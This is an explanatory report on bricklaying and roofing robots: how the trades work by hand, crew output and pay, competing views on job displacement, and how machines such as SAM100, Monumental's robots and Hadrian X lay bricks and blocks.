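# Bricklaying and roofing robots: what they can do and what they mean for construction crews

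## How brick walls and shingled roofs are built, and who builds them

Bricklaying robots pick up bricks or blocks, coat them with mortar or adhesive and set them in a wall according to a digital plan. Roofing robots lay asphalt shingles in rows and nail them to a sloping roof. Both have been used on real building sites, and both take over the repeated placing of a standard piece. Bricklayers and roofers also do a good deal of other work, and the amount largely determines how much the machines change their trades. This report therefore starts with how people do the work by hand.

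### Building a brick wall

The brick on most new buildings is a veneer, an outer skin one brick thick in front of the wall that carries the load. Its bricks usually run lengthwise in every course, or horizontal row. Because no brick extends into the wall behind, metal ties usually have to hold the two together, according to *Bricklaying Methods*, an older training manual.

Work starts with setting out, in which the mason reads the drawings, measures from fixed reference points and marks the line of the wall. *Good Site Practice and Workmanship* (2023), the Brick Development Association's guide for British sites, advises masons to lay one course without mortar first to see how the bricks fall around doors and windows. This helps because bricks vary in size. A standard British brick is nominally 215 mm long, and masons plan on 225 mm for a brick plus its joint. In the looser of the association's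 two tolerance classes, bricks can run from 209 to 221 mm, a 12 mm range that is wider than the 10 mm joint. Masons absorb the difference by making some joints thicker and others thinner, largely by eye. A bricklaying machine also needs some way to handle this variation.

The scaffold comes next. *Bricklaying Methods* has crews plan it before they lay any bricks, so that it doesn't get in anyone's way or interrupt the supply of bricks and mortar. On larger jobs, contractors often use mast climbers, which are platforms that travel up the face of the building. The Red Seal Program's *Red Seal Occupational Standard* (2021) for Canadian bricklayers says mast scaffolding spares masons excessive bending and lifting.

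A mason builds the corners of a brick wall first, a few rows, or courses, at a time. Each course is shorter than the one below, so the bricks form steps, and the mason checks them with a level. The mason then stretches a string line between the corners, lays the bricks in between, and moves the line up for the next course. A mason can also fix a straight pole at each corner and run the line between the poles, as O*NET OnLine's *Brickmasons and Blockmasons*, a US government task list for the trade, describes. With either method, the wall's accuracy depends on its corners, and many people can lay bricks along a line before they can build a corner.

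For each brick, the mason spreads a bed of mortar, coats the brick's end with mortar, presses it down to the line, taps it level and scrapes off the excess. The bed joint underneath and the upright joint at the end should both be full. The Brick Development Association says partly filled upright joints are the main cause of rain getting into brickwork. They are also easy to hide, because a dab of mortar at each edge looks the same from outside as a solid joint. Masons should take bricks from at least three packs at once, so that differences in colour are spread across the wall instead of forming bands.

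Besides laying bricks, the mason cuts them to fit with a saw, or with a hammer and a broad chisel. As the wall rises, the mason sets ties in the bed joints and must keep the cavity behind clear of mortar droppings, which can carry water across. At openings, the mason sets lintels to support the brick above and places trays over them to drain water out through small gaps called weep holes.

Once the mortar has stiffened a little, the mason tools the joints, pressing and smoothing them with a shaped iron. The right moment depends on the brick, the mix and the weather, and the association's only guidance is that an experienced bricklayer gets a feel for it after the first few courses. The crew then cleans off the smears and covers the work against rain.

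Fresh mortar can bear only so much weight, which limits how high a mason or a robot can build in a day. The association tells crews to stop at 1.2 m, or sixteen courses, and sooner with dense bricks or in bad weather. A British wall takes about 59 bricks per square metre, so a mason who lays 500 in a day covers about 8.5 square metres, or seven metres of wall at the full 1.2 m height. A faster mason or robot needs a longer wall to keep working all day.

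### Replacing a shingled roof

Most roofing is replacement, and according to an older careers guide from Vault, about 75 percent of the work is on existing buildings. The typical American house has a steep-slope (pitched) roof with asphalt shingles. Low-slope roofs, the nearly flat kind on warehouses and shops, usually have waterproof membranes, and laying those is a different job from shingling.

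The crew begins with tear-off, prying up the old shingles and nails with flat-bladed shovels and throwing them into a trailer. Until the shingles are off, the crew can't see the whole deck, the plywood or boards underneath, or judge how much of it has rotted. After replacing the bad sections, the roofers roll out underlayment, overlapping strips of felt or synthetic sheet that stop water that gets past the shingles.

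Roofs tend to leak at interruptions such as chimneys, vent pipes, walls, and the valleys where two slopes meet. Roofers seal these places with flashing, strips of metal or membrane that they nail or cement over the joint. Some flashing goes on before the shingles and some goes on course by course alongside them, so it is hard to make flashing a separate stage.

Roofers lay shingles from the lower edge upward, so that each course covers the nails of the one below, and snap chalk lines across the roof to keep the courses straight. *Automated Shingling Robot*, a student project by Patel, Reddy and colleagues, was designed for the standard American shingle, which measures 12 by 36 inches and takes four nails. With the usual five inches showing, 80 shingles and 320 nails cover 100 square feet, a unit roofers call a square. Roofers cut shingles to fit at roof edges, in valleys and around pipes,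 according to O*NET OnLine's task list for the job. They cap the ridge with folded shingles, often over a vent that lets air out of the attic. Finally, they clean up, which includes dragging a magnet across the lawn to collect stray nails.

After the tear-off, most of the remaining work on a plain rectangular slope is shingling. If the slope has two chimneys and a few dormer windows, cutting and flashing take up much more of the day.

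### Crews and a day's output

A masonry crew consists of masons, tenders and a foreman. The foreman typically checks the setting out, orders materials and deals with the main contractor. Tenders keep the masons supplied with bricks and mortar. My Next Move's *Helpers--Brickmasons, Blockmasons, Stonemasons, & Tile & Marble Setters*, a US careers profile, also lists mixing mortar, putting up scaffolding and sawing materials to size among their tasks. An anonymous contributor to the British forum thread *temper my expectations of block brick laying speed* says the normal gang is two bricklayers and one labourer, and reckons that a quick labourer can serve four. A forum post is weak evidence, but the two-and-one gang is a familiar British arrangement.

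Roofing crews divide the work more loosely than bricklaying crews. Helpers carry bundles, tear off old shingles and clean up, while experienced roofers do the flashing, valleys and ridge. On a small crew, everyone may tear off old shingles in the morning and nail down new ones in the afternoon.

The usual baseline for manual bricklaying is 300 to 500 bricks a day. *Lay It Again, SAM* (Kamys, 2015), a trade-magazine article about the launch of an American bricklaying robot, uses this range, and comparing the robot with the low end makes it look better. Other estimates are close to 500 or slightly higher. *Masonry and Concrete*, a handbook on house building, gives a skilled mason's average as 530 standard American "modular" bricks a day, or 125 heavyweight or 160 lightweight concrete blocks. *How many bricks can a bricklayer lay in a day?* (2024), from the British tradespeople directory Checkatrade,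 gives around 500 for a good bricklayer on a standard wall with no complications. For a long open wall, 500 is probably the fairer comparison, while 300 is more plausible for a wall with many windows and corners.

Masonry Magazine's *We Don’t Have a Manpower Problem, We Have a Production Problem* (2018) gives a far higher figure than any of these, claiming that some contractors who pay bonuses routinely get 1,600 modular bricks per man per day. The article argues for bonus schemes and relies on what contractors told its author, so 1,600 is better read as an upper limit than as a typical rate.

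Masons spend little of their day lifting, at least when they work with blocks. *A Biomechanical Analysis of Laying Concrete Block* (Marks and Vi, 1999), which filmed an experienced instructor at an Ontario training centre, estimates that a worker laying 200 blocks a day spends between half an hour and an hour lifting them, though its figure of five to seven seconds a lift works out at less than 25 minutes. The rest of the time goes on scooping mortar, tapping blocks into place, levelling and setting the line. The study covered only one instructor in a controlled setting, and bricks are much lighter than blocks. Still, the finding weakens the case for machines sold mainly on their ability to do the lifting.

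Estimators commonly allow about five squares of shingles a day for one roofer on a simple roof, or roughly 400 shingles and 1,600 nails. This is a pricing convention, rougher than a measured average, and it excludes tear-off and deck repairs.

### Jobs, pay and employers

In the American figures below, job counts and masons' pay come from O*NET OnLine, and 2025 pay comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that tracks jobs and wages. The helpers' figures come from the bureau's *Construction Laborers and Helpers*, and the outlook for the two main trades comes from O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry*.

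| Occupation | Jobs | Median yearly pay | Outlook, 2025–35 | Openings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brickmasons and blockmasons | 74,100 (2024) | $60,800 (2024) | slower than average growth | 4,100 |
| Masons' and tile setters' helpers | 14,100 (2025) | $47,550 (2025) | 12% fall | 1,100 |
| Roofers | 166,700 (2024) | $55,440 (2025) | faster than average growth | 12,000 |
| Roofers' helpers | 6,100 (2025) | $44,160 (2025) | no change | 600 |

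Both trades pay somewhat more than the median for all American occupations, which was $50,980 in 2025. The lowest-paid tenth of roofers earn $37,460 or less and the highest-paid tenth earn $81,720 or more, according to My Next Move's *Local Salary Info for Roofers*.

The helper counts look too small. If the two-and-one gang were the American norm, 74,100 masons would need more than 30,000 tenders, but the official category has only 14,100 people, some of whom assist tile setters. Many tenders are presumably counted as general construction labourers, a category of about 1.5 million, so any effect of robots on tenders will be hard to see in these statistics. The bureau expects demand for some kinds of helper to keep falling, which it attributes to prefabricated components.

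These forecasts are very uncertain. A year earlier, the same official series projected that employment of brickmasons would grow by 3 to 4 percent over the decade, with 5,600 openings a year. In 2015, Kamys cited a bureau forecast of 34 percent growth in ten years for brick, block and stone masons to support the claim that the robot would eliminate no jobs.

Few of these workers are employed by the main contractor, which usually hires a masonry firm for the brickwork and a roofing firm for the roof. Either firm may hire smaller gangs in turn. Among American construction labourers and helpers, the bureau finds that 32 percent work for specialty trade contractors and 24 percent are self-employed. Payment tends to depend on the amount of work done. Masonry firms "only get paid based on materials in place", according to Masonry Magazine, and British gangs may work for a day rate or a price per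 square metre. The likely buyer of a robot is therefore a specialist subcontractor, often a small one. A bricklayer replaced by a robot may not have been an employee, in which case nobody records a layoff.

Migrants do much of the work. Construction Coverage's *The Fastest-Growing Jobs in Construction*, citing the American Institute of Architects, reports that about one in eight US construction workers is undocumented. This second-hand figure covers all the building trades together and leaves out migrants with legal status, so the full migrant share must be higher. Employers have a direct interest in immigration policy, and in July 2025 the Mason Contractors Association of America endorsed the Dignity Act, a bill that combines border security with immigration reform.

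### Displacement, deskilling and intensification

Most disputes about how robots will affect these workers use one of three terms. Displacement is the loss of tasks or jobs from workers to machines, as when a contractor puts a robot on a long façade and hires two masons instead of five. Deskilling is a fall in the skill that a job requires or that its holders acquire. For example, an apprentice who spends three years feeding bricks to a machine and tooling the joints behind it may never learn to build a corner. Intensification is more effort, speed or strain in each hour of work, such as a mason would feel when tooling joints behind a machine that lays bricks three times as fast as a person. All three can happen without robots. A bonus scheme that takes a mason from 500 bricks a day to 1,600, for instance, may intensify the work.

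### The first site robots

The first construction site robots were developed in Japan, for jobs other than bricklaying and roofing. By about 1980 the country's big contractors had an ageing workforce and struggled to recruit young people into work with a reputation for being dirty, dangerous and hard. Several of them ran their own research laboratories, which was unusual for builders. In 1983 Shimizu, one of the largest, brought out a robot that sprayed fireproofing onto steel beams, and Japanese firms followed it with machines that trowelled concrete floors, lifted ceiling panels and painted façades. Each did a single task, and people still had to move it, set it up and finish the edges. Around 1990 some contractors tried enclosing the top of a high-rise in a covered, partly automated factory that climbed as the building grew. Japan's property boom then collapsed, and much of the demand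 for these systems disappeared. In the 1990s engineers, largely in Germany, built experimental robots to lay bricks and blocks.

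## Three views of what robots will do to bricklayers and roofers

The German machines mostly remained prototypes. The first bricklaying robot used for paid work on ordinary commercial sites was SAM (Semi-Automated Mason), which the American firm Construction Robotics unveiled at a trade show in 2015. The firm's co-founder Scott Peters told Alsever for *How robots are changing the construction industry* (2019) that some masons there were "super excited" and others "scared to death".

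People in and around the trade have argued for three outcomes. Robots may do work that contractors can't find anyone to do. They may take jobs and leave the trade with much less skill and bargaining power. Or they may remain a curiosity, as earlier machines did. Roofers have had little part in the argument, probably because the first machines to reach the market laid bricks.

### Robots fill a gap

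Salar al Khafaji founded Monumental, an Amsterdam company whose small robots lay brick on sites in the Netherlands and Britain. He argues that robots in other industries make labour cheaper or redundant, but that in construction "there's not enough people to do the work", as he told Wessling for *What bricklaying has taught Monumental about robots in construction* (2026). Fortune (2024) made the same case when the company announced its plans, reporting that the Netherlands needs 100,000 new homes a year and has the workers for 60,000. Longbottom, a British inventor whose machine was building a test house at Everingham, gave a similar reply to the charge that robots destroy trades. He said in RIBA Journal's *Construction could take just two weeks* that Britain is "chronically short of bricklayers".

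If all the local masons already have work, a robot lets a contractor build walls that would otherwise have waited. Todd Berich, who runs a masonry firm in Englewood, Colorado, described being in that position around 2018. His crew had spent several weeks learning to run SAM on a new elementary school. He told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that he wanted the robot so he could stop turning customers away: "Right now I have to tell them 'no'." Michael Walsh, a bricklayer on the job, said SAM eased the load on his body and wasn't going to replace anyone.

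The best evidence for this view concerns price. Monumental's founders expected to have to undercut human masons. *The Bricklaying Robot That Raised $32M and Built 100 Houses*, in the trade newsletter Bricks & Bytes, reports that they found customers didn't care about a lower price, because no crews were available at any price. Customers can go back to a human gang at any time. Monumental charges about as much as a human gang, so contractors aren't hiring it to save on wages.

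This is the founders' own account of their customers, however, and "at any price" can't be literally true. A high enough offer would draw masons from other contractors and, over some years, bring more people into the trade. The customers presumably meant that they couldn't get a crew at the price they were used to paying.

Some union officials also see little to fear. Richard Tolson, who directs the bricklayers' union council in New Jersey, treated robots as one more skill for members to master when he spoke to NJBIZ for *Preparing for change* (2018). He compared them to the walk-behind and then ride-on machines that were added to the hand trowel for finishing concrete floors, which people still had to operate. But one person on a ride-on machine does the work of several people with hand trowels. Tolson's example shows that the trade survived the machines, but not how many finishers each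 floor now needs.

Contractors who have tried robots tend to be reassuring too. In BuiltWorlds' *Construction's Robotic Risk Dilemma*, Jorge Tubella, who leads robotics research at the American builder Haskell, said people in 2017 expected construction robots to displace workers but "the complete opposite" was happening. He gave no count. In the same article, Mihir Somalwar of Diverge, a company owned by the contractor Hensel Phelps, argued that robots shift tasks instead of removing jobs. He gave the example of a machine that marks out floor plans, which lets a field engineer with a tablet do what workers used to do on their knees. But the engineer and those workers may well be different people, and an occupation loses work when one of its tasks shifts to another occupation.

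A labour shortage doesn't rule out replacement, either. Singapore's building industry wants robots to replace human labourers so that it can rely less on foreign workers and attract more local ones, according to Ng's *Turning to robots amid S'pore's construction labour crunch* (2026). Encouraged by public agencies, builders there have used more than 25 types of robot on 60 projects. The shortage is real, but its size depends partly on how many migrants the government admits, and the robots replace migrants who were helping to fill it.

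### Robots take jobs, skill and bargaining power

In early 2018, Jill Manzo and Frank Manzo IV of the Midwest Economic Policy Institute, a research group, and Robert Bruno of the University of Illinois estimated that automation could displace or replace 2.7 million American construction workers by 2057. That is 49 percent of the blue-collar workforce they projected. They told Construction Dive that they had asked what would happen if construction lost jobs to machines as manufacturing had. For manufacturing, they relied on Ball State University research that attributed 87 percent of the jobs lost between 2000 and 2010 to automation and higher productivity.

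Tank Transport's *Robots Will Disrupt Construction Industry* gives the clearest account of the method. The researchers took federal job counts for several building trades and assumed that employment would grow by 6.5 percent each decade until 2057. They then multiplied each trade's projected employment by the share of its tasks that the consultancy McKinsey estimated machines could do.

For example, the published estimate is that 435,000 carpenters, or 50 percent, would be displaced. This implies that the researchers expected about 870,000 carpenters in 2057 before displacement, and growth of 6.5 percent a decade implies about 680,000 at the start. The remaining 435,000 would be roughly a third fewer than at the start.

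The shares for the trades come from Tank Transport, ENR's *Trainers Sharpen Worker Skills for Automation* and ForConstructionPros' *Automation Could Displace 2.7 Million Construction Workers by 2057*.

| Trade | Share of tasks that machines could do |
|---|---|
| Painters | 90% |
| Cement masons | about 90% |
| Operating engineers, who run cranes and earthmovers | 88% |
| Carpenters | 50% |
| Plumbers | 50% |
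| Electricians | 42% |
| Sheet metal workers | 39% |
| Construction labourers | 35% |
| Roofers | 31% |

Roofers have the lowest share. By the same arithmetic, their trade would be about 11 percent smaller in 2057 than at the start, because growth would offset most of the loss. None of the three accounts gives a figure for bricklayers. The cement masons in the table finish concrete, which is a different trade.

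The researchers also estimated how much pay displaced workers would lose. Between 2010 and 2017, 2.6 million people moved from construction into other jobs, and their pay fell by an average of 32 percent. The displaced jobs would pay about $127.5 billion a year, and 32 percent of that is the $41 billion annual loss in the forecast. Lower spending by displaced workers would then eliminate nearly 500,000 jobs outside construction. Some of the 2.6 million probably left by choice, for instance to escape the physical strain, so a bricklayer replaced by a machine might lose more or less than 32 percent.

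The weakest step is the multiplication, because it treats a share of tasks as a share of jobs. Frank Manzo conceded this to Construction Dive, saying the trades will need people as long as machines can't do all of the work. If a machine took over 31 percent of a roofer's tasks, the firm might cut the crew, or keep it and finish more roofs. The forecast includes only the first possibility. It also holds growth at 6.5 percent a decade no matter how cheap building becomes.

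The calculation also leaves out cost. *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic, found that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people in just 0.3 percent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. These figures cover the whole economy, so they can't be compared directly with the 49 percent for construction. But a method that leaves out prices can't show when jobs will be lost, and 2057 is only the year to which the job counts were projected.

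The researchers were fairly open about the study's limits. ForConstructionPros calls it a "thought experiment", and the university's Labor Education Program, in its introduction to *The Potential Economic Consequences of a Highly Automated Construction Industry*, calls it a "theoretical assessment". Frank Manzo expected no huge effects within five years. Bruno was firmer about the direction, telling DWM for *Construction automation could kill millions of jobs* (2018) that it was most likely a matter of "when— not if". The 2.7 million is best treated as a hypothetical estimate, and it is poor evidence about bricklayers in particular.

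Bob Arnold was national director of the training arm of the International Union of Bricklayers and Allied Craftworkers when Alsever interviewed him in 2019. Members had welcomed MULE, a lift assist that carries a heavy block while the mason guides it into place. SAM, from the same makers, was different, he said, "because they feel that it's replacing them, and, in a way, it could." The union trained members to use the machines anyway.

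Alsever also described a Navy dormitory in Illinois where 20 masons worked with SAM. They laid far fewer bricks than masons once did and spent their time on quality and on cleaning up mortar joints. Alsever doesn't say how many masons the job would have needed without the robot, so the example doesn't show whether SAM reduced the size of the crew.

Mollie Claypool, an architecture professor at University College London, is the bluntest critic, though she develops building robots herself. She objects to large machines that someone else owns and brings into an otherwise unchanged industry. Asked about the jobs that robots create for operators and loaders, she said companies talk about retraining so that the public won't hate them, and called it a "PR pitch". She also said Britain could lose 600,000 jobs to automation in 20 years, but didn't name a source for the figure. In Cousins's interview,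 *Who is site automation good for?*, she mainly asked who owns the technology and who may deploy it.

Robots could weaken bricklayers' bargaining power, an effect that would be harder to see than layoffs. Greg Lalevee, who heads a New Jersey local of the operating engineers' union, told NJBIZ that factory robots "did a lot of damage" to the United Automobile Workers, and he wanted his members to be ready before the same thing reached construction. When bricklayers are scarce, they can ask for more money because the contractor has nobody else to call. If a robot subcontractor offered to build the same wall at the old price, the contractor could refuse, and the bricklayers would lose a raise without anyone losing a job. If so, the robots that al Khafaji describes as filling a gap could weaken bricklayers by filling it. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the effect would be difficult to isolate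 in wage data.

### Robots stay marginal

Brian Kennedy, the bricklayers' union's policy director, was calmer than Arnold. He told KQED that there were "lots of things that SAM isn't capable of doing" and that these needed skilled bricklayers. He said the union wasn't standing in the way of technology and supported whatever helped the masonry industry. Zak Podkaminer, operations manager at Construction Robotics, which sells SAM, made a similar point to ENR, saying that building jobs generally have too many variables for robots.

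The fullest case is Brian Potter's *Where are the robotic bricklayers* (2021). Potter, who writes about construction productivity, starts by observing that bricklaying looks ideal for a machine because the work is heavy and repetitive and the bricks are nearly identical. Inventors patented bricklaying machines in 1899, 1904 and 1924, and tried again in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers turned to robot arms in the late 1980s. Yet almost none of these efforts succeeded commercially, and Potter looks for the reason in the work itself.

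Potter argues that laying a brick requires constant judgement. Mortar varies from batch to batch and stiffens or loosens as the mason works it, so the mason has to keep checking and adjusting to get each brick level. He compares this with using a nail gun, where the tool supplies the force and a person only decides where the nail goes. Many inventors avoided the problem by designing walls without mortar, and the researcher Pritschow wrote in 1996 that mortar was too difficult to handle. By Potter's reasoning, roofing should be easier to automate, at least on open slopes, because a shingle lies on a flat deck and needs only nails. But nail guns have already made nailing quick, so a robot would have less time to save.

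SAM had solved much of the mortar problem by 2021 but still struggled. Potter found that at its best it laid bricks about five times as fast as a person, but on short walls it had trouble beating human masons. It couldn't turn corners or finish joints. It also disrupted the work around it. On one job, its platform was too heavy for the wall's bracing, which slowed the whole project. On another, the masons changed the brick size and the crew had to rebuild the robot's digital map of the wall.

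Contractors have reason to be wary of such surprises. Whoever is operating the machine is generally liable for an accident, Craig Maiwald of the toolmaker Hilti told BuiltWorlds. Maiwald, who sells construction robots, says "they're not very smart" and expects any large-scale replacement of workers to take a generation.

Events since 2021 have weakened part of this case, and a century of failed attempts is now a poorer guide than it was when Potter wrote. Monumental's robots can now build corners and leave openings for windows, al Khafaji says in *How Monumental taught robots to think like masons* (IO+, 2026), although a mason still has to install the lintels. The company has more than 150 robots and has laid the brickwork of more than 100 homes, nearly half of them in the three months to July 2026.

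The scale is still tiny. Even if all those homes were in the Netherlands, they would be about one in 600 of the homes the country has enough workers to build in a year. Al Khafaji himself says that construction robotics is still at the stage of small pilots and that fully autonomous homebuilding is decades away.

Potter thinks bricklaying robots could still become very attractive if they were smaller and faster and could handle corners and joints. He also suggests that better robots may do even more for timber or steel than for brick, a possibility that people on all sides tend to overlook. Masonry robots might then succeed only briefly before other ways of building overtook them. Bricklayers would lose work in that case too, but to robots that build with other materials.

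### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute is about how much of the job a machine can do. Kennedy's confidence rested on a list of things SAM couldn't do, but robots become able to do more over time. Monumental at first paid masons to build the corners that its robots couldn't, and now it doesn't need them for that. The setting matters as much as the machine. *In the age of AI, should we tell our kids to become bricklayers?* (Alter, 2026) cites a finding from Anthropic's index that robots and AI could do 49.8 percent of the work in places designed around machines but only 1.9 percent in unstructured places such as building sites. Those shares appear to cover all American physical work, not bricklaying specifically, but they suggest that moving wall-building into factories could affect masons more than putting robots on scaffolds.

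A machine that can do the work may still cost too much. SAM sold for about $400,000, a lot for the small firms that do most brickwork. Monumental avoids this problem by selling finished walls, but it hasn't published its margins, its robots' uptime or their speed against a human crew. If it is losing money on each wall, its investors are covering part of the cost, and its prices understate what robot bricklaying costs.

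If robots make walls cheaper, whether bricklayers lose work depends on how much more wall people order. If a robot halves the hours that masons spend on each square metre, total hours hold steady only if builders put up twice as much brickwork. McKinsey, whose percentages were used in the 2018 forecast, expects the number of construction jobs worldwide to grow, by up to 200 million by 2030 if countries close their gaps in infrastructure and affordable housing. Closing those gaps depends mostly on public budgets and has little to do with the price of a wall. Where there is a backlog of unbuilt homes, cheaper or more plentiful brickwork could plausibly raise output for some years. Doubling output would be much harder, because brickwork is only one part of what a house costs.

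Nearly everyone in the debate recommends training, but they disagree about its purpose. Tolson wants bricklayers who can also run robots, and his union has added robotics to its two New Jersey training centres. The 2018 researchers wanted more apprenticeships, partly to retrain people who had lost their jobs. Neither plan settles how a beginner would learn to build a corner. Robots are best at the long straight runs that a beginner can manage. If machines take over those runs, contractors will have less work suitable for an apprentice and less reason to hire one.

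Monumental owns its robots and charges by the wall, so it can keep the gains from any hours saved or pass them on in a lower price. A masonry firm that buys a machine keeps the gains until competitors buy one too. Masons gain if their pay rises, their day gets shorter or their work gets lighter, but none of these is guaranteed. McKinsey expects higher wages for workers with advanced skills and slower wage growth for those who do repetitive tasks, over a transition that could last a decade or longer. Construction Management reported that Frank Manzo proposed taxing companies whose productivity rises because of robots. Governments would spend the money on vocational training or on a basic stipend for workers displaced by the machines.

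## How bricklaying robots work and what they have built

Most of the published evidence on robot bricklaying comes from four machines. SAM100 (the production version of SAM) and Monumental's robots lay small bricks in mortar, mainly for the visible outer layer of walls. Hadrian X, from the Australian company FBR, and WLTR, from the Czech start-up KM Robotics and the Austrian brickmaker Wienerberger, glue large structural blocks. Gluing blocks is much easier for a machine, which explains much of the difference in advertised speeds. This is hard to see from the advertised figures because some makers count bricks, some count blocks and some count square metres.

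### SAM100: a robot arm on a scaffold

SAM100 is an industrial robot arm on a rail that runs along a scaffold or mast climber in front of the wall. A tender loads bricks onto a conveyor and keeps a hopper filled with mortar. The arm grips a brick, holds it in front of a nozzle that squeezes mortar onto it, and presses it into the wall. When the arm has laid all the bricks within reach, it moves along the rail.

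A platform sags and sways as people walk on it, so the arm's base can't serve as a fixed point. SAM's reference is a laser that moves up and down between two poles at the ends of the work area, much like a mason's corner poles and string line. Sensors detect tilt and movement, and the software corrects the arm's aim. The crew prepares a digital map of the wall beforehand, which gives the position of each brick.

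SAM compensates for uneven bricks mostly with mortar, as a mason does. If the arm sets the top of every brick at the same line, a thin brick gets a thicker bed. This handles the normal variation within a batch, but a change of brick size requires rebuilding the map, as on the job Potter described.

A mason works right behind the robot's arm, scraping off the mortar that squeezes out and tooling the joints. Masons also set the wall ties, build the corners and lay the awkward bricks around openings.

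At the Poff Federal Building in Roanoke, Virginia, SAM laid 250,000 bricks, 70 percent of the total, at about 3,000 a day. At that rate, the robot's share took about 83 days of laying. People laid the remaining bricks, which numbered more than 100,000. If these were standard American modular bricks, at about 73 per square metre including joints, SAM covered about 41 square metres of wall a day, or about 5 an hour over an eight-hour shift.

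A skilled mason lays about 530 such bricks a day, so the arm was nearly six times as fast as one mason. But the arm needs a crew. If that crew is an operator, a tender and two masons, it produces 750 bricks per person per day, against about 350 for a conventional gang of two masons and a labourer. On that assumption, SAM roughly doubles output per person on the stretches of wall that suit it. People probably laid the other 30 percent of the bricks more slowly than average, since they presumably got the parts that the robot couldn't do.

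### Monumental: three small robots

Monumental divides the work among three robots built on a common platform. Pisa lays bricks, Petra brings them and Panama brings mortar, according to Wessling. Pisa has two arms that resemble tiny tower cranes, one that picks up and places bricks and one that squeezes out mortar. The two supply robots take over much of the carrying that SAM leaves to a tender. Al Khafaji thinks automating the carrying matters as much as automating the laying, because construction workers spend so much time moving materials in wheelbarrows.

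Mortar was the hard part of Pisa's design. It sometimes behaves like a solid and sometimes like a liquid, so a pump setting that suits one batch may be wrong for the next. IO+ reports that the company's nozzle adjusts its vibration and flow rate while it works.

The robots rely on fixed, mushroom-shaped units around the site to track their positions and supply mobile, satellite and Wi-Fi connections. Monumental's software, Atrium, combines the architect's drawings with a live 3D model and data from the robots. Working out where the first brick goes is difficult for people too. Al Khafaji points out that a skilled mason needs string lines and a total station, a surveying instrument that measures angles and distances.

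Pisa handles uneven bricks with computer vision models that identify each brick, measure it and find its corners. With that information, the software can, in principle, centre a long or short brick in the same space and vary the width of the upright joints to make up the difference, as masons do by eye.

A couple of weeks before one of its early deployments, the company learned that the bricks would be pitch black. Its vision model had been trained on ordinary red bricks and some lighter ones and couldn't recognise the black ones, so the team collected new images and retrained the model for the job.

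The likely reason is that black brick reflects little light, so its edges hardly stand out from the shadows around it. A mason would barely have noticed the change. The fix was quick, though, and a retrained model can run on every robot in the fleet. Al Khafaji uses the story to argue for getting robots onto real sites early, and says the company still needs more examples of brick colours, weather and regional practice before it can grow tenfold without things breaking. Nobody can predict how long that will take, because it depends on how many more surprises there are.

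People still operate the robots and install lintels, and the company visually inspects each finished section. Neither Wessling nor IO+ says who sets the wall ties or tools the joints.

In October 2026 Monumental released video of a house in Almere, near Amsterdam, where al Khafaji says the robots laid all the bricks. Madata.GR's *Ρομπότ έχτισαν όλους τους τοίχους κατοικίας στην Ολλανδία* (2026) reports that the work included curved walls, several types of brick and recessed lettering, and that the robots worked from special scaffolding. Curves and lettering are an advance on the straight runs that earlier machines could manage. The article doesn't give the build time or the number of people on site, and al Khafaji's claim doesn't cover lintels, ties or finishing.

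Monumental has used its robots on more than 100 homes, a school and a hotel. The company counts homes rather than square metres of brickwork. As a rough guess, a modest Dutch house might have 50 to 100 square metres of outer brickwork, which would put the homes at 5,000 to 10,000 square metres in total.

The size of Monumental's fleet is a poor guide to how much it builds. With more than 150 robots, it would have about 50 teams of three. The company completed roughly 50 homes in the three months to July 2026, or about one per team. Two bricklayers and a labourer could lay the brick for one home in a week or two. Some robots were presumably on larger buildings, and others may have been new, in testing or waiting for work.

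### Why large blocks and glue suit a machine

Hadrian's largest block measures 600 by 400 mm on its face, so about four cover a square metre, compared with 59 British bricks. A robot that takes ten seconds per placement would need almost ten minutes to lay a square metre of bricks, but only about 40 seconds with these blocks. Masons can't gain as much speed from larger blocks, because a 45 kg block is too heavy for a person to lift all day, though a machine can handle it easily.

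The adhesive matters as much as the size of the units. Mortar bonds the units and also fills the gaps between those that don't quite match, so a brick's final height depends on the mortar beneath it. A robot has to use measurement or control in place of the constant judgement Potter described.

Joints made with adhesive or thin-layer mortar are only about a millimetre thick. Factories grind the tops and bottoms of many clay blocks flat for these joints, so the height of each course is largely set before the blocks reach the site. The robot's main task is then to put each block in the right place.

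The drawback is that a thin joint can't correct for errors. If every block is 1 mm too tall, ten courses come out 10 mm too high, and a tilt in the first course continues up the wall. Masons therefore usually set the first course of ground blocks in ordinary mortar and level it carefully. The robot's job is easier partly because the factory has already ground the blocks to size and the mason has leveled the first course.

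Adhesive also sets quickly. FBR's adhesive cures in about 45 minutes, according to the company's *FAQs*, so a machine can build higher in a day than it could with mortar.

Render or cladding usually covers structural blocks, so nobody has to tool the joints or worry about smears. FBR says Hadrian leaves skilled masons free for "face brick", meaning brick that stays visible. Glued-block robots therefore do a narrower job than bricklayers, and their speeds can't be compared directly with those of SAM or Monumental's robots.

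### Hadrian X: a boom that corrects itself

Hadrian X looks like a truck-mounted crane. A worker in a telehandler, a forklift with a telescopic arm, loads pallets of blocks onto it. According to Global Construction Review's *Hadrian bricklaying robot upgraded for US market*, robots inside the truck unpack the pallets and cut blocks with a circular saw where the plan requires it. The blocks then travel down a 32-metre boom to the laying head, which coats them with adhesive and sets them according to a digital plan. FBR says the machine applies adhesive to each block as it lays it, although Oitzman (2024) reported in *1st Hadrian X bricklaying robot arrives in U.S* that the adhesive goes on after the wall is complete.

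FBR's *Shuttle block delivery system* says the boom can build three storeys from the roadside and lay blocks within 50 mm of an existing wall. The boom also makes it hard to position blocks accurately, which is the machine's main difficulty. A factory robot calculates its gripper's position from its joint angles, which is accurate enough for a short, stiff arm bolted to a concrete floor. On a 32-metre boom, an error of one hundredth of a degree at the base moves the tip by more than 5 mm. Wind, heat and the boom's own movement can easily cause larger errors.

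FBR keeps the laying head steady with a system called dynamic stabilisation. Lasers and other sensors measure how far the head has strayed from its intended position, and the head moves the opposite way to cancel the error, so the block stays almost still even when the boom sways. According to FBR's *Bringing Robotics Out of the Factory*, the system makes thousands of adjustments per second. Reber, in *Construction Disruption*, repeated a figure of 2,000 measurements a second and wrote that the machine could hold a 20 kg block steady in a 20 mph wind. Electronics360 lists a maximum wind speed of about 37 mph and reports that the machine can work in light rain.

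Reber says Hadrian can saw or mill blocks of the wrong size before laying them. This makes sense with a thin glue joint, because the machine has to correct the block rather than adjust the bed beneath it.

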